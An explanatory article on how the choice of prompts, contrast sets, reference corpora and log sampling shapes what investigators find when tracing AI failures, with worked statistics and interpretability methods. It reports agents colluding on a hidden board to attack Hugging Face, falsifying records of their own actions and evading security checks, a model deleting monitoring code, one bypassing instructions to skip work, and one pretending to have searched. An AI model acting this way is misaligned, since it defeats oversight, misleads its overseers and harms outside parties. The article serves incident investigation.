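# How the choice of prompts and datasets shapes the mechanism found when investigating an AI failure

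## Where the choice of prompts enters an investigation

A root-cause investigation of an AI failure is an attempt to explain why a deployed model did something its developer did not want, well enough that the developer can prevent it from happening again. The investigator works mostly from recorded conversations, usually far more than anyone can read. The investigator therefore selects some, compares them with other prompts (a prompt is the whole text a model receives before it answers), and often uses a third set of texts to work out what the parts of the model do. Each of these choices can change which cause the investigator finds.

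In a fairly simple case from July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began posting replies for which its team later apologised. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a code update had brought back old instructions and was live for 16 hours. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the team described "multiple ablations and experiments" on the instructions, which presumably means that they removed lines and watched what changed. They blamed three lines, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and another that told it to reply just like a human. This explains the behaviour in terms of the model's input, and finding out why those lines had that effect would require looking inside the model.

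### What an investigator does

Bad behaviour alone rarely shows what caused it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating models after incidents, opens with a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, say because it was trying to make a program faster, a filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them will be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way round the filter. The essay describes ten alarming cases in which closer investigation found a more mundane explanation.

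The investigator starts by reading transcripts, including any written reasoning from the model, and forms hypotheses. The investigator then runs the same prompt many times, because a model's answers vary from run to run and a rate is more informative than a single bad reply. Next, the investigator edits one thing in the prompt and checks whether the rate changes. In a small example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model explaining a short piece of code traced every step correctly and then, about 87% of the time, gave the wrong range for the output. A finished report in that paper's format lists each cause with the edit that changed the rate, as well as the hypotheses whose edits had no effect on it.

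Investigators check a hypothesis mostly by testing its predictions. In the worked example in *Why did my model do that?*, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a small change to a code library, but many old type errors blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, it violated its instructions by getting the change through without fixing the errors. Its written reasoning included remarks about how much work the fixes would be. If the model was trying to avoid work, it should use workarounds less often when there are fewer errors, and the rate did fall when the researchers reduced the number of errors. Aditya and Gerson call edits of this kind by far their most effective way to verify a hypothesis, but they caution that it can be hard to know what an edit really changed.

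All this needs access and time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, wants outside investigators to be able to run the models, reproduce the behaviour and read complete transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents came to hack the AI company Hugging Face. The three people who investigated had a total of six days at OpenAI, which was too little time to read everything.

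### An invented example: refunds that never came

In this invented example, a company's support assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations in a month. In 2,000 of them, it confirms a refund that the company never issued. Those 2,000 conversations are the *failure population*, meaning all the real cases of misbehaviour that an explanation has to cover.

A *mechanism* is the internal computation behind a behaviour, described precisely enough to test with interventions. Three mechanisms produce these failures. In mechanism A, the refund tool returns an error and the model treats the error as a success. In mechanism B, the model copies a phrase like "your refund is on its way" from earlier in the chat. In mechanism C, the user insists and the model gives in.

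| Mechanism | Failures | Share of failures | Users who complain | Complaints | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: misread tool error | 1,000 | 50% | 1% | 10 | 20% |
| B: copied phrase | 700 | 35% | 1% | 7 | 14% |
| C: insistent user | 300 | 15% | 11% | 33 | 66% |
| Total | 2,000 | 100% | 2.5% | 50 | 100% |

The company has only 50 complaints to work from, not this table. People who push hard for a refund also complain more, so C accounts for 66% of the complaints but 15% of the failures.

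Suppose the investigator draws five complaints at random. These five are the *incident prompt set*, the failures the investigator studies. There is a 31% chance that they include no case of A, the most common mechanism, and a 79% chance that at least three of them are cases of C. If the investigator then picks one complaint at random to trace in detail (an *exemplar prompt*), the chance that it is a case of C is about two in three.

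The mistake could also remain unnoticed after the repair. If the company fixes C completely and nothing else, monthly complaints fall from 50 to 17, which looks like success, but 1,700 customers a month still hear about refunds that do not exist.

### Neurons, features and circuits

Reading the transcripts may not distinguish A from C, since an insistent user can also run into a tool error. If it doesn't, the investigator can look at the model's internal activity. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and reworks that list layer by layer to predict the next word. A *neuron* is one position in the list at a given layer.

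A *feature* is a direction in the model's activity, in effect a weighted pattern across many neurons, that researchers take to represent something, such as a tool error or an angry customer. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a single neuron's activity may be related to many unrelated features, which researchers call superposition.

To find features, investigators often train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network. It converts the activity at one layer into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and is trained to reconstruct the original activity from the nonzero entries. Each entry corresponds to one direction, which investigators hope a person can name. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) argues that without a known right answer, nobody can verify whether such a feature is genuine or an artefact of the reconstruction.

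A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on a task. The circuit for mechanism A might run from components that process the tool's reply to components that raise the probability of the word "confirmed".

Part of a model may be active during a failure without contributing to it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats intervention on the model as the test of a mechanistic hypothesis. In *ablation*, the simplest intervention, the investigator switches a part off by setting its activity to zero or to an average value, then checks whether the false confirmations stop. In *steering*, the investigator pushes the activity along a feature's direction and checks whether the behaviour appears.

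*Activation patching* replaces the activity of one part of a model with that part's activity on another prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) illustrates it with two landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activity, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, overwriting one part's activity with the saved version. If "Paris" becomes more probable than on the second run, that part matters to the answer. In the refund case, the researcher would save the activity from a failing chat and patch it into a run on a *contrast prompt*, one without the behaviour or its trigger.

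### What a finding depends on besides the model

The result of such a test depends on the failures studied, the contrast prompts, the reference data and the method. One OpenAI investigation has all of these in a single formula. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that its developers had trained to give inaccurate health information and that went on to misbehave much more broadly. They collected 35 pairs of answers, one bad and one good, each pair from the same prompt. They then scored every feature with

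$$\delta = -(g\cdot d)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d\big)$$

Here $d$ is the feature's direction, $a$ is the model's activity at one point in the prompt, and $\bar a$ is its average activity over a large collection of prompts. The term $g$ is the rate at which the model's loss on the answer changes with the activity (a lower loss means a more probable answer). The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the feature were set to its average level. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the score over the prompt, subtracted the good answer's score from the bad one's, averaged the differences over the pairs, and kept the 100 features with the highest results. Other failures would have changed $a$ and $g$, other good answers would have changed the scores they subtracted, and another large collection of prompts would have changed $\bar a$, the level at which a feature counts as "off".

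A circuit search can find different components even when the prompts come from the same data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) redrew its prompts at random from the same data and searched for the circuit again. The average overlap between circuits was 0.561, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. That is a large change for prompts from a single source, though a different set of components need not mean a different mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work in which individual components changed during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same.

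Investigations of deployed models also depend on the choice of prompts, on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* found that the company's models had picked up an odd habit of mentioning goblins from reward signals in training. According to The Deep Feed (2026), 66.7% of the mentions came from the 2.5% of traffic that used a personality called "Nerdy". An investigator who left out that traffic would have missed two thirds of the mentions and the best clue to their cause.

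Contrast prompts determine which difference the comparison picks up. Comparing a failing refund chat with one where the tool call succeeded highlights the parts of the model that handle tool results, while comparing it with a chat with a calmer customer highlights the parts that respond to pressure. *CircuitSteer* (2026) kept the failing prompts fixed and changed only the contrasts. For toxic text, replacing the original contrasts with unrelated web text produced a circuit whose connections had an overlap of 0.07 with those of the original circuit, although the steering direction derived from it stayed fairly similar and still worked. For sycophancy, where the failing prompts were multiple-choice questions, the method found nothing when the contrasts were ordinary prose. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends small differences between prompts for exploring and a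 wide range of prompts for confirming.

Researchers use reference data to name what a feature represents. They usually run a *reference corpus*, a large body of text, through the model and read the *top-activating examples*, the passages on which the feature is most active. For the highest-scoring feature in Dupre la Tour and Mossing's study, these passages came from a web corpus, and GPT-5 summarised them as long-form political argument. When the researchers steered a model with the same feature, it produced aggressive and incendiary text, so they named the feature "provocative". If they had used only the corpus, they might have reported a feature for politics. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a single neuron's apparent meaning could change with the corpus.

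The method can affect which mechanism an investigator finds even when all the data stay the same. OpenAI researchers earlier looked for the features whose activity rose most after training on bad advice, and found several that suggested misaligned personas. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, they looked instead at the features whose activity fell most, and found helpful-assistant personas. Interventions supported both findings, so one investigator could correctly report that the model had gained a bad persona and another that it had lost a good one.

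Patching involves a similar choice between "noising", which puts activity from the contrast prompt into the run that shows the behaviour, and "denoising", which does the reverse. If the behaviour needs two parts together, noising reveals both because breaking either one stops the behaviour, whereas restoring just one does not bring it back. If either part is enough alone, denoising reveals both and noising misses them.

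Looking inside the model does not automatically make a method better. Anthropic tested whether AI predictors could judge if a given prompt edit would change a model's behaviour. Predictors with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than one that saw only the transcript.

### The steps at which somebody makes a selection

In the refund case, the investigator or someone upstream makes a choice at each of these points:

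1. Defining the failure. Does "your refund should arrive soon" count as a false confirmation? The answer sets the failure population.
2. Receiving cases. Complaints, automatic monitors and staff reports each bring in a different mix of A, B and C.
3. Sampling. Somebody decides how many of the available cases to study, and which.
4. Reproducing the failure. The investigator reruns the model from a *prefix*, a recorded conversation up to the point where the model's next reply is regenerated, and may shorten it or put a stand-in where the live refund tool was.
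5. Editing the prompt. An edit that nobody thinks to try cannot support or refute anything.
6. Labelling neurons and features. This takes a reference corpus, and a decision about which levels of activity to look at. For a vision model the counterpart is a *probe dataset*, a set of images with concept labels.
7. Finding a circuit. Researchers often generate their prompts from a *template*, a fixed sentence pattern in which they change a few words, and they need contrast prompts to go with them.
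8. Pooling or splitting the failures. An average over all 2,000 would blend three mechanisms into one. The term for failures that look alike but have different mechanisms is *mechanistic heterogeneity*.
9. Testing the explanation. The investigator sets some failures aside before the analysis (*held-out failures*) and uses them only for the test. If they come from the same pile of complaints, about two thirds of them will again be C, and an explanation that covers only C will look much better than it is.

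## Defining the failures to be explained and how cases reach the investigator

Before choosing any transcripts, the investigator has to say which failures the explanation should cover. In the refund example, the investigator could define them as every reply in which version 4.2 of the assistant, in the company's web chat in July, told a customer in any country that a refund had gone through when the payment records show none. This specifies the model version, product, period, users and behaviour, and anyone with the payment records can check whether a case counts. "The assistant lies about refunds" would be too loose.

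Defining a failure without specifying the model version can merge failures with different causes. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an internal OpenAI research model and about 5% were copies of the publicly deployed GPT-5.6 Sol. An explanation drawn from the research model may not hold for Sol. The investigators could not rerun the research model to compare the two because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

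The period an investigation covers matters just as much. OpenAI limited that investigation to June 26 through July 13, 2026. The period began the day a model first gained administrator access to an internal software repository and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they compromised OpenAI's own systems after July 13. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that the dates and the list of permitted questions were far too narrow. The dates seem reasonable for explaining how this attack happened, but they are a poor choice for explaining why these models behave this way, because that would also require examining the training incidents.

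### Deciding what counts as a case

Public definitions of an AI incident are mostly based on harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, counts an event if someone alleges that an AI system was involved in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. This criterion suits a public record but is awkward for finding a mechanism, because the same model output can lead to harm in one case and not in another. For example, a customer who receives a false refund confirmation suffers no harm if a member of staff happens to notice the error and issues the money by hand.

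It can also be unclear where one case ends and the next begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty components came into use. Editors could record one incident or one for each family, so incident counts do not measure how many failures occurred. Chatbots make cases even harder to separate, since even a rare error can affect thousands of people in nearly the same way. The database's editors have proposed cataloguing such repeats as "variants" of a known incident.

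Different judges will also count different cases. METR used an AI classifier to look for agents that were interested in tampering with the records of their own actions. The classifier seems to have applied this criterion narrowly, and it flagged at least 20% of the agents. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also included some other ways of interfering with the scoring. An investigator explaining "the tampering" would have more than twice as many agents to study under the looser criteria, and their behaviour would be more varied.

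Human judges also drift from the definitions they are meant to apply. In 2023 the AI Incident Database's editors began tagging official responses from the companies involved in incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that 97% of the tagged reports did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims or legislators instead.

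### Complaints, the press and incident databases

A failure produces a complaint only if the user notices it, minds it and takes the trouble to report it. In the refund example, insistent users complain more often, so mechanism C dominates the complaints. A kind of failure can be entirely absent from the complaints if users don't notice it, as when they believe a wrong answer.

Press coverage also depends on journalists' judgement of what is worth a story. Richards and colleagues note that the incidents in the media tend to be surprising or controversial, that some harmed groups get more coverage than others, and that harms nobody has yet articulated well probably get none. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts news reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and some decline. A declining theme might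 mean that the failures became rarer or that editors lost interest in them. Coverage may also vary with a country's media and an outlet's politics, the subject of *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025).

All of this also applies to the AI Incident Database, because its entries are built on media reports. Richards and colleagues analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports it held in March 2025. They write that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the press reach the database, and that almost all the reports are in English. Most contributors have submitted just one report, while a handful have submitted hundreds, and the most prolific are current or former editors.

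An incident can have anywhere from 1 to 58 reports, but this count is a poor measure of public interest because often a single person submitted most of the reports. One of these submitters told the researchers that they stopped looking when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues warn that this cluster could result from sampling, because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports.

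Trends in the number of reports over time can also mislead. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a non-peer-reviewed student project on the database's blog, attributes a fall in reports in 2022 to a limitation in data collection. Someone who only plotted the entries by year could conclude that AI caused less trouble that year.

Editors of the AI Incident Database apply a consistent test to submissions. Under the database's editorial guide, they check whether the entry is a specific event, whether it would have happened without the AI system, and whether the harm goes beyond ordinary friction. MIT's *Incident View* uses a language model to classify the database's incidents by type and severity of harm, with agreement comparable to that between two human experts. Better checking and labelling improve the entries, but they cannot add cases that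 nobody submitted. MIT still warns of sampling bias, because reporting is voluntary.

The bigger problem for an investigator who wants a mechanism is missing information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. It recommends that developers and deployers retain activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give investigators access on request. An investigator can't rerun a failure without the prompt, so an incident database is useful for learning that a kind of failure exists but is a poor source for an incident prompt set.

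### How OpenAI chose the Hugging Face transcripts

A developer with full logs can search them instead of waiting for reports, but the cases it finds then depend heavily on how it searches. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found and used a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had no direct access to OpenAI's data and had to ask for transcripts.

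OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts at first, and about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. On their second visit, they learned that OpenAI had found these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or of the vulnerabilities that the agents used.

To find out how much this search had missed, the investigators used a copy of the message board, which did not depend on the search. They drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators traced only three of these to any of the 285 transcripts. A more detailed search by OpenAI traced six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with around 300 messages that were very clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for matches that the tracing missed, it put the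 coverage at roughly 30%, which means that a search designed to find the intrusion had missed most of the related activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search. It searched this benchmark's transcripts from July 7 to July 13 for a single string of text that marked use of the message board. This found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these were among the earlier 285, so the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts in all.

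They then checked coverage again with another 100 random messages. An AI agent working for them found the exact action that wrote 93 of the messages. It linked six more to an agent in the transcripts without finding the action, and it could not find the author of the last one. METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of that activity, since many have gaps or end early. With one message in 100 untraced, the true share from other sources could be nearly 5%, so "well over" is perhaps slightly generous, but coverage is still far higher than the earlier 30%.

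However, the check samples messages from only one board, so it cannot reveal agents that cooperated only elsewhere. METR also scanned its transcripts for other channels and judged that they carried a small minority of the relevant communication. But most of those transcripts were included because the agent had used the main board, so the scan provides little evidence about agents that never used it.

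### Whether the wider set changed the conclusions

METR does not report that the wider set overturned any major conclusion, but it does say the investigators learned several things on the third visit. They discovered that agents had successfully falsified some records of their own actions, and eventually found such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts. They pieced together the order of events in the agents' larger projects. They also realised that a word that kept appearing on the board, which they had taken for the name of a project phase, was the name of an agent, usually one that organised much of the work.

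It is hard to know how much of this came from the extra transcripts, because the investigators also added new automated searches on the same visit. One was a search for tampering, which they wrote after follow-up work found falsified records that an earlier search for deception had missed. METR does not report results from the same search on the old and new sets side by side, so readers cannot separate the effect of more data from the effect of better search questions. The investigators did not rerun some analyses, and they reran others too late to use the results fully. For instance, they ran the search for agents evading automated security checks again, this time on the full set, but did not have time to read and incorporate much of the output, so the report includes examples from the earlier search of the 285 transcripts.

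The wider set did matter for questions about how common something was. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents on the board took part in the attack. Nobody could have estimated that share from transcripts picked for signs of intrusion, because those were much less likely to include agents that stayed out of the attack.

### Searching for conversations in which the user becomes unhappy

A keyword search works only if somebody already knows what the failure looks like in text. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes a way to look for failures that nobody has thought of. It relies on users reacting when a model fails them, sometimes without realising that it has failed.

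Reasoning models, which Sheahan calls AI judges, read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow this use of their data. They look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused it, and group the problems into themes. In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and ChatGPT didn't check what the user wanted before supplying code that deleted entire rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user ran the code and reported the loss.

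Sheahan reports that conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. She gives neither the number of conversations nor the underlying rate. If the rate doubled from 1% to 2%, 98% of the conversations with worsening sentiment would still contain no violation. A judge may also be more likely to find fault with the model when it sees an annoyed user, which would inflate the ratio.

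Even if the doubling is exactly right, the search may reach only a small part of the failure population. Suppose that mood worsens in a share $s$ of all conversations, and that violations are twice as common there as elsewhere. The share of violating conversations that the search can reach is then

$$\frac{2s}{2s+(1-s)}=\frac{2s}{1+s}$$

If $s$ were 10%, this would be about 18%. The other 82% would be in conversations that the judges never examine for violations.

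Those conversations probably contain different kinds of failure too. Users who enjoy flattery aren't upset by it, and users who get help harming someone else may be delighted. Sheahan's judges caught a case where the model helped rewrite a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in scams, but only because the user's messages expressed distress. She calls this catch fortunate. The method also misses users who have opted out of data use, and it has few user messages to examine when an agent runs for hours without a person replying.

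In the refund example, customers whose chats fail through mechanism A or B would mostly leave happy, because they have just been told their money is on the way. In chats that fail through mechanism C, the customers are already arguing before the model gives in. A sentiment search would therefore probably over-represent C, much as the complaints did.

Sheahan reports two checks on the judges. On a test set labelled by human experts, more capable models were better at finding real problems without raising false alarms. The test set contained a higher proportion of problematic behaviour than ordinary traffic. The judges also reproduced known differences between models, such as the complaint that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o, which Sheahan notes matched feedback on social media. This is decent evidence that the judges read conversations well, but weaker evidence that they find problems that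 users miss, because social media and the sentiment search both depend on users being displeased.

### Why the investigator also needs successes

Suppose the investigator somehow obtained all 2,000 false refund confirmations, with no reporting bias whatsoever. This would still not be enough to find out what sets them apart from the other 998,000 conversations. Say the assistant apologises in 90% of the failures, while the refund tool returns an error in 55% of them. Going by the failures alone, the apology looks like the better suspect. The successes reverse this:

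| What happened in the chat | Failures | Successes | Failure rate when it happens | Failure rate when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant apologises | 1,800 (90%) | 898,200 (90%) | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Refund tool returns an error | 1,100 (55%) | 9,980 (1%) | 9.9% | 0.09% |

Apologies are common throughout the table and make no difference to the failure rate, while tool errors raise it about a hundredfold. The table contains 9,980 conversations in which the tool returned an error and the assistant did not falsely confirm a refund. These are especially useful because something in them must differ from the conversations in which the same error led to a false confirmation.

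The Hugging Face investigation has a gap of this sort, because METR's main analysis left out the agents that never used the board. METR says that the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task, and the benchmark's developers estimate that about 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so if it spread the tasks evenly, several thousand of them had impossible tasks. Only about 1,200 agents of any kind used the board, so most agents with an impossible task probably never did. Their transcripts could show why, for example whether they ran out of budget, never came across the board, or decided against using it.

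Adding successes helps only if they are collected the same way as the failures. If the investigator takes failures from complaints and successes from ordinary logs, the comparison will reflect whatever makes people complain. Insistent customers would be much more common among the failures, and the investigator could easily conclude that insistence causes most false confirmations, when mechanism C accounts for only 15% of them. Drawing both groups from the logs would be better. If only complaints are available, a fairer comparison is with complaints from customers who were told their refund had gone through and were in fact paid.

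## Sampling failures from production logs

Production logs avoid the bias in complaints, but nobody has marked the failures in them. In the refund example, someone has to check each conversation against the payment records. Suppose the investigator can check 5,450 of the month's million conversations. Which ones they choose affects both how many failures they find and which mechanisms those failures come from.

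### Uniform sampling

In a uniform sample, every conversation is equally likely to be selected, so the mix of mechanisms in the sample matches the mix in the logs, apart from random variation. The investigator also doesn't need to know in advance what a failure looks like.

OpenAI has used this design to look for new kinds of misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases. They sampled user turns uniformly and regenerated the replies with a newer model. An automated audit of such replies would have caught "calculator hacking" before GPT-5.1 came out. The model used its browser as a calculator but acted as if it had run a search. Nobody was tracking this behaviour, so a search for known problems would probably have missed it.

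The main weakness is that the sample contains few examples of a rare failure. The 5,450 conversations would contain only about 11 false refunds. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes the same problem at YouTube, where staff estimate what share of videos break each rule. They need roughly 100 violations to get the relative error down to 20%, and a uniform sample often contains no violations of the rules that are broken less often. To find 100 false refunds, the investigator would have to check about 50,000 conversations.

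A sample with no failures still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is $r$, the chance that $n$ conversations are all clean is $(1-r)^n$, which falls below 5% once $r$ exceeds about $3/n$. A clean sample of 5,450 conversations is therefore compatible with up to 550 failures in the month. Meta likewise publishes only an upper limit for violations that people very rarely see.

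### Sampling by classifier score

Suppose the company has a classifier, trained on past complaints, that flags 10,000 of the million conversations as likely false confirmations. These contain 1,200 of the 2,000 failures. Counting flags would not measure how common the failures are. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes a similar point about hate speech, where removals can rise because there is more of it, because a platform moderates more, or because its policy changed.

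Checking only flagged conversations is tempting, since 12% of them are failures, compared with 0.2% of all conversations. But then the other 800 failures could never enter the sample. The investigator instead checks 500 flagged conversations and 4,950 unflagged ones, and gives each failure a weight of one over its chance of selection:

$$\hat T=\sum_{i\in s}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $s$ is the sample, $y_i$ is 1 if conversation $i$ is a failure and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is its chance of selection. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. A failure with a 1-in-200 chance of selection counts as 200 failures when it is selected, so on average it counts once.

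| Group | Conversations | Checked | Chance of selection | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | about 60 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 4,950 | 0.5% | about 4 | 200 | 800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,450 | | about 64 | | 2,000 |

The variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\sum_h N_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}$$

where group $h$ has $N_h$ conversations and failure rate $p_h$, and the investigator checks $n_h$ of them. The flagged group contributes about 21,000 and the unflagged group about 160,000, for a standard error near 420. A uniform sample of the same size has a standard error near 600, and it would take about 11,000 uniform checks to match the weighted design.

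The gain is smaller than the jump from 11 failures to 64 suggests, because four conversations account for 40% of the estimate. Sampling one more or one fewer such conversation would change the estimate by 200. A standard formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$ with $w$ as the weights, gives about 22, so the 64 failures give an estimate about as precise as 22 equally weighted failures would.

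The reported uncertainty can also be too small. There is about a 9% chance that the 4,950 unflagged conversations contain at most one failure. If they contain one, the estimate would be around 1,400 and the calculated standard error about 245, so the usual 95% interval would exclude the true figure of 2,000. Liu warns that uncertainty is understated whenever low-scoring regions yield few positives, and that sampling by score makes this worse by drawing fewer samples from those regions.

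### How large platforms use classifier scores

Pinterest has run this kind of sampling every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that using classifier scores to choose the sample found 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of checks.

Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the score to different powers before using it to set the chance of selection. Using the unmodified score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46% compared with ignoring it, but using the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the unmodified score. Making the classifier worse at distinguishing violations from harmless content hardly biased the estimate, but it widened the interval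 by up to 63%.

Liu derives that the sampling rate at each score should be proportional to the square root of the failure rate at that score. Failures are about 150 times as common among the flagged refund chats as among the rest, so the investigator should sample the flagged chats about 12 times as heavily. The design above samples them 10 times as heavily, which is close enough. Liu also recommends mixing in some uniform sampling in case the classifier is wrong. If at least 10% of the draws are uniform, no item can have more than ten times the weight it would have in a purely uniform sample.

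The estimates so far assume perfect grading, but graders make mistakes, and when failures are rare, false alarms can make up a large share of the apparent failures. Dobi and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the grader wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, so about half of the apparent violations are false. In the refund sample, that error rate would produce about five false alarms among the unflagged conversations, more than the four real failures there. Each false alarm would count as 200, raising the estimate to about 3,000, and an investigator who traced those five would be looking for the causes of failures that hadn't happened.

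Only about nine unflagged conversations would look like failures, so the investigator can recheck them all by hand. Outsiders usually can't do this. For example, *YouTube's VVR Methodology*, Analysis Group's external assessment of YouTube's figures, did not evaluate the quality of the human reviews or the details of the classifier, and its author had no access to the underlying data.

### Weighting the mechanisms as well as the total

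The investigator also needs the weights to work out how common each mechanism is. A classifier trained on complaints would probably be best at catching mechanism C, which accounts for most of them. Suppose it flags the failures in these proportions:

| Mechanism | Flagged failures | Unflagged failures | Expected in the sample | Unweighted share | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: misread tool error | 700 | 300 | 36.5 | 57% | 50% |
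| B: copied phrase | 220 | 480 | 13.4 | 21% | 35% |
| C: insistent user | 280 | 20 | 14.1 | 22% | 15% |

Without weights, C looks slightly more common than B, although B causes more than twice as many failures. With weights, the shares are right on average, but more than two thirds of the estimate for B rests on two or three unflagged conversations, and the sample has a 9% chance of containing no unflagged B failures. If these failures differ from the flagged ones, the investigator has very few examples to study, even with weights.

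### How many failures the investigator needs

Suppose a mechanism causes a share $p$ of the failures. Each failure drawn at random misses it with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of meeting it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

To have at least a 95% chance of including a mechanism that causes a share $p$ of failures, a random sample needs $n\ge \ln(0.05)/\ln(1-p)$ failures. That is 19 failures for a share of 15% and 59 for a share of 5%. With a 15% share, mechanism C would appear among the 11 failures from the uniform sample about 83% of the time.

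These are minimum figures, because one case of a mechanism is rarely enough to study it, and the investigator may not recognise that case as different from the others. The share $p$ is also a share of the failures in the pool being sampled. If the investigator draws only from flagged conversations, even a thousand failures won't reveal a mechanism whose failures the classifier never flags.

The formula requires a guess at $p$, which is hard to make for mechanisms that nobody has thought of. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't require one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines this estimate as the fraction of a sample made up of elements that appear exactly once. Suppose a uniform sample yields 40 failures, of which 20 involve misread tool errors, 13 involve copied phrases and 5 involve insistent users. The other 2 resemble neither each other nor any of the rest. Each is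 the only one of its kind in the sample, so the estimate is that 2/40, or 5%, of all failures belong to kinds not yet seen.

To see why this works, let kind $i$ have share $p_i$. The probability that it appears exactly once in $n$ draws is $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, so the expected fraction of the sample belonging to kinds seen once is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

This is exactly the expected unseen share after $n-1$ draws, one fewer than the sample has, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the bias falls as $1/n$, and the worst-case average squared error is about $0.61/n$. For 40 failures, this corresponds to an error of about 12 percentage points, so the 5% above is rough.

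A low estimate doesn't prove that nothing is missing. With 11 failures, there is a 17% chance that C doesn't appear. A and B would then nearly always appear at least twice each, making the estimate zero even though C causes 15% of failures. The estimate also depends on how the investigator sorts the cases, since merging mechanisms tends to make it too low and treating every failure as its own kind makes it 100%. It also requires independent draws from the same pool, so the investigator can't apply it to the raw counts from a sample that favours flagged conversations.

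*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from kinds a sample missed entirely to kinds with too few examples to rely on. That seems closer to what an investigator needs, since someone who wants five cases of each mechanism before tracing any should care about every mechanism with fewer than five.

### Sampling across clusters of topics

Another way to avoid depending on one classifier is to group the conversations and draw a few from each group, so that common topics don't crowd out unusual ones. Each sampled conversation then gets a weight equal to the size of its group divided by the number drawn from that group.

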